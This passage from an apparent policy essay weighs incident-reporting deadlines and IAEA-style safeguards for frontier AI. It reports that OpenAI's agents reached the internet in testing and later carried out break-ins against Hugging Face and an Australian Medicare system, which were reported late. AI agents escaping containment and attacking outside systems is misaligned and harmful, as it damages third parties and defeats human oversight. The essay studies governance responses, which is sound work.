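Deadlines like those in American state laws work better. The next table applies New York's 72-hour deadline and California's 15-day deadline from three possible starting points. The exercise is hypothetical and concerns only timing, not whether either law covered these events.

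| When the clock starts | Due within 72 hours | Due within 15 days | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 May: a team sees models reach the internet | 29 May | 10 June | Break-ins on 18 June and 11–13 July |
| 20 July: OpenAI traces the Hugging Face attack to its agents | 23 July | 4 August | Public statement on 21 July |
| 12 August: OpenAI has logged the Medicare break-in | 15 August | 27 August | E-mail on 10 September |

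A reporting deadline would have changed nothing in the Hugging Face attack, because OpenAI announced its role within a day of discovering it. In the Medicare case, Australia would have heard 14 or 26 days earlier and could have closed the flaw sooner. But 55 of the 84 days passed before OpenAI knew, and only a duty to monitor agents and examine their logs could have shortened that period.

A report on the May escape (first row) would have helped most, because it would have arrived before either break-in, even with the longer deadline. The escape had not yet harmed anyone outside the company, so the rule would have had to cover near misses as well as completed attacks. The regulator would also have needed to recognise the danger and order the tests to stop. Neither is certain, and the warning looks clearer in hindsight than it did in May.

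On 16 September, OpenAI set its own deadlines in *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, where misalignment means behaviour that departs from a model's goals, instructions or safety limits. The company aims to publish simple cases within six business days and those that need minor investigation within 12, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*. Complex cases, including those that affect outsiders, have no fixed deadline, and Hugging Face would have been one of these. Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* reports that the company intends to give an initial notice "as soon as possible" in such cases. The most serious incidents therefore still have the loosest timetable. The framework came out six days after the e-mail to Australia and did not appear to mention that case.

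A legal duty would remove the company's discretion over which cases to report. This matters because the two break-ins were not isolated. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, counts 80 known incidents, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, and complains that OpenAI has not answered his office's detailed questions. OpenAI replies that he has singled it out for a problem that every major developer has found. That reply has some merit, since Anthropic, Meta and the Chinese developer Moonshot AI have also disclosed incidents months late. But it supports a rule that binds all developers more than it supports letting each decide what to report.

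One objection to short deadlines is that early reports contain mistakes, as the one about credentials did. Another is that publicising a security flaw before anyone has fixed it invites further attacks. A confidential first notice, followed by corrections, answers both objections. Kwon drew a similar lesson at the Australian inquiry, saying that it is "better to inform, even with partial information". Incident reports can also be easier to check than most declarations, because the victim's computers may hold an independent record. Australian officials used their own logs to check what OpenAI had told them. The OPCW can make that kind of comparison only for trade.

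Who receives a warning matters as much as how soon it is sent. If OpenAI had followed the chemical model and told only the US government, or only the California office that receives incident reports, the Australian government might have waited even longer to hear. Jacobs (2025) notes in *California becomes first state to require AI companies to disclose safety protocols* that the state's law covers cyberattacks that an AI carries out by itself, but reporting to California does not fix a flaw in an Australian system. Developers should therefore have to warn the victim and their own national authority at the same time. Every country would also need a contact point that someone monitors day and night, which a law or an inbox alone would not provide.

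### What nuclear safeguards would add

Chemical inspectors visit a large number of plants, but only occasionally. The IAEA tracks uranium and plutonium so that it can tell whether a state has moved them out of peaceful use. Between visits, it uses seals on containers and cameras that run all the time. According to Andersson Sundén and colleagues, the IAEA carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year across more than 1,300 facilities. That is more than two per facility a year, compared with one chemical inspection per facility every 25 years. The comparison is rough because an activity may involve less work than an inspection, but the IAEA's checks are clearly more intensive.

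Frontier AI resembles the nuclear case in having few important sites and a scarce ingredient, chips, that inspectors can count. A seal on a rack of chips would show whether someone had moved them, and a permanent power meter would show when they were running. The resemblance ends once the chips are switched on, because they can be used for a forbidden training run without leaving the rack, while uranium in a sealed container does nothing that inspectors need to worry about. Nuclear accounting also offers no way to deal with the copying of model weights.

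Continuous tracking also shares a weakness with the chemical system, because it covers only what a state has declared. Iran started a secret nuclear programme around the turn of the century, and Iranian whistleblowers exposed it before IAEA inspectors confirmed the violation. As Wasil recounts, the United Nations imposed sanctions, and Iran accepted extensive inspections in a deal that took effect in 2016. The United States left the deal two years later. The IAEA could supply the evidence, but the response depended on the major powers, as it did for the OPCW in Syria.

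An AI regime would need parts of both models, and some things that neither has.

| Task | Best source | What would have to change |
|---|---|---|
| Locate the chips and notice when they move | Nuclear: accounts, seals and cameras | Add serial numbers and power meters |
| Get reports from private companies | Chemical: National Authorities and declarations | Replace yearly filing with deadlines of hours or days |
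| Protect trade secrets during visits | Chemical: managed access | Guard weights much more strictly than process data |
| Investigate undeclared sites | Chemical: challenge inspections | Let suspicious computing data trigger them, so that no state has to accuse another |
| Establish what the chips computed | Neither | Develop and test repeat runs, chip logs and network taps |
| Judge whether a model is dangerous | Neither | Agree on tests and on who bears the burden of proof |
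| Warn other countries quickly | Nuclear: the IAEA's Incident and Emergency Centre | Staff an equivalent for AI incidents |

Governments could probably set up the emergency centre first. The IAEA's centre shares information during a nuclear emergency and helps countries ask for assistance. An AI version would need a list of national contacts, staff who answer at any hour, and laws that require developers to call. Governments could set it up without a compute threshold, access to weights or agreement about which models to ban. In September 2026, it could have got OpenAI's warning to the right Australian officials on the day OpenAI sent it.
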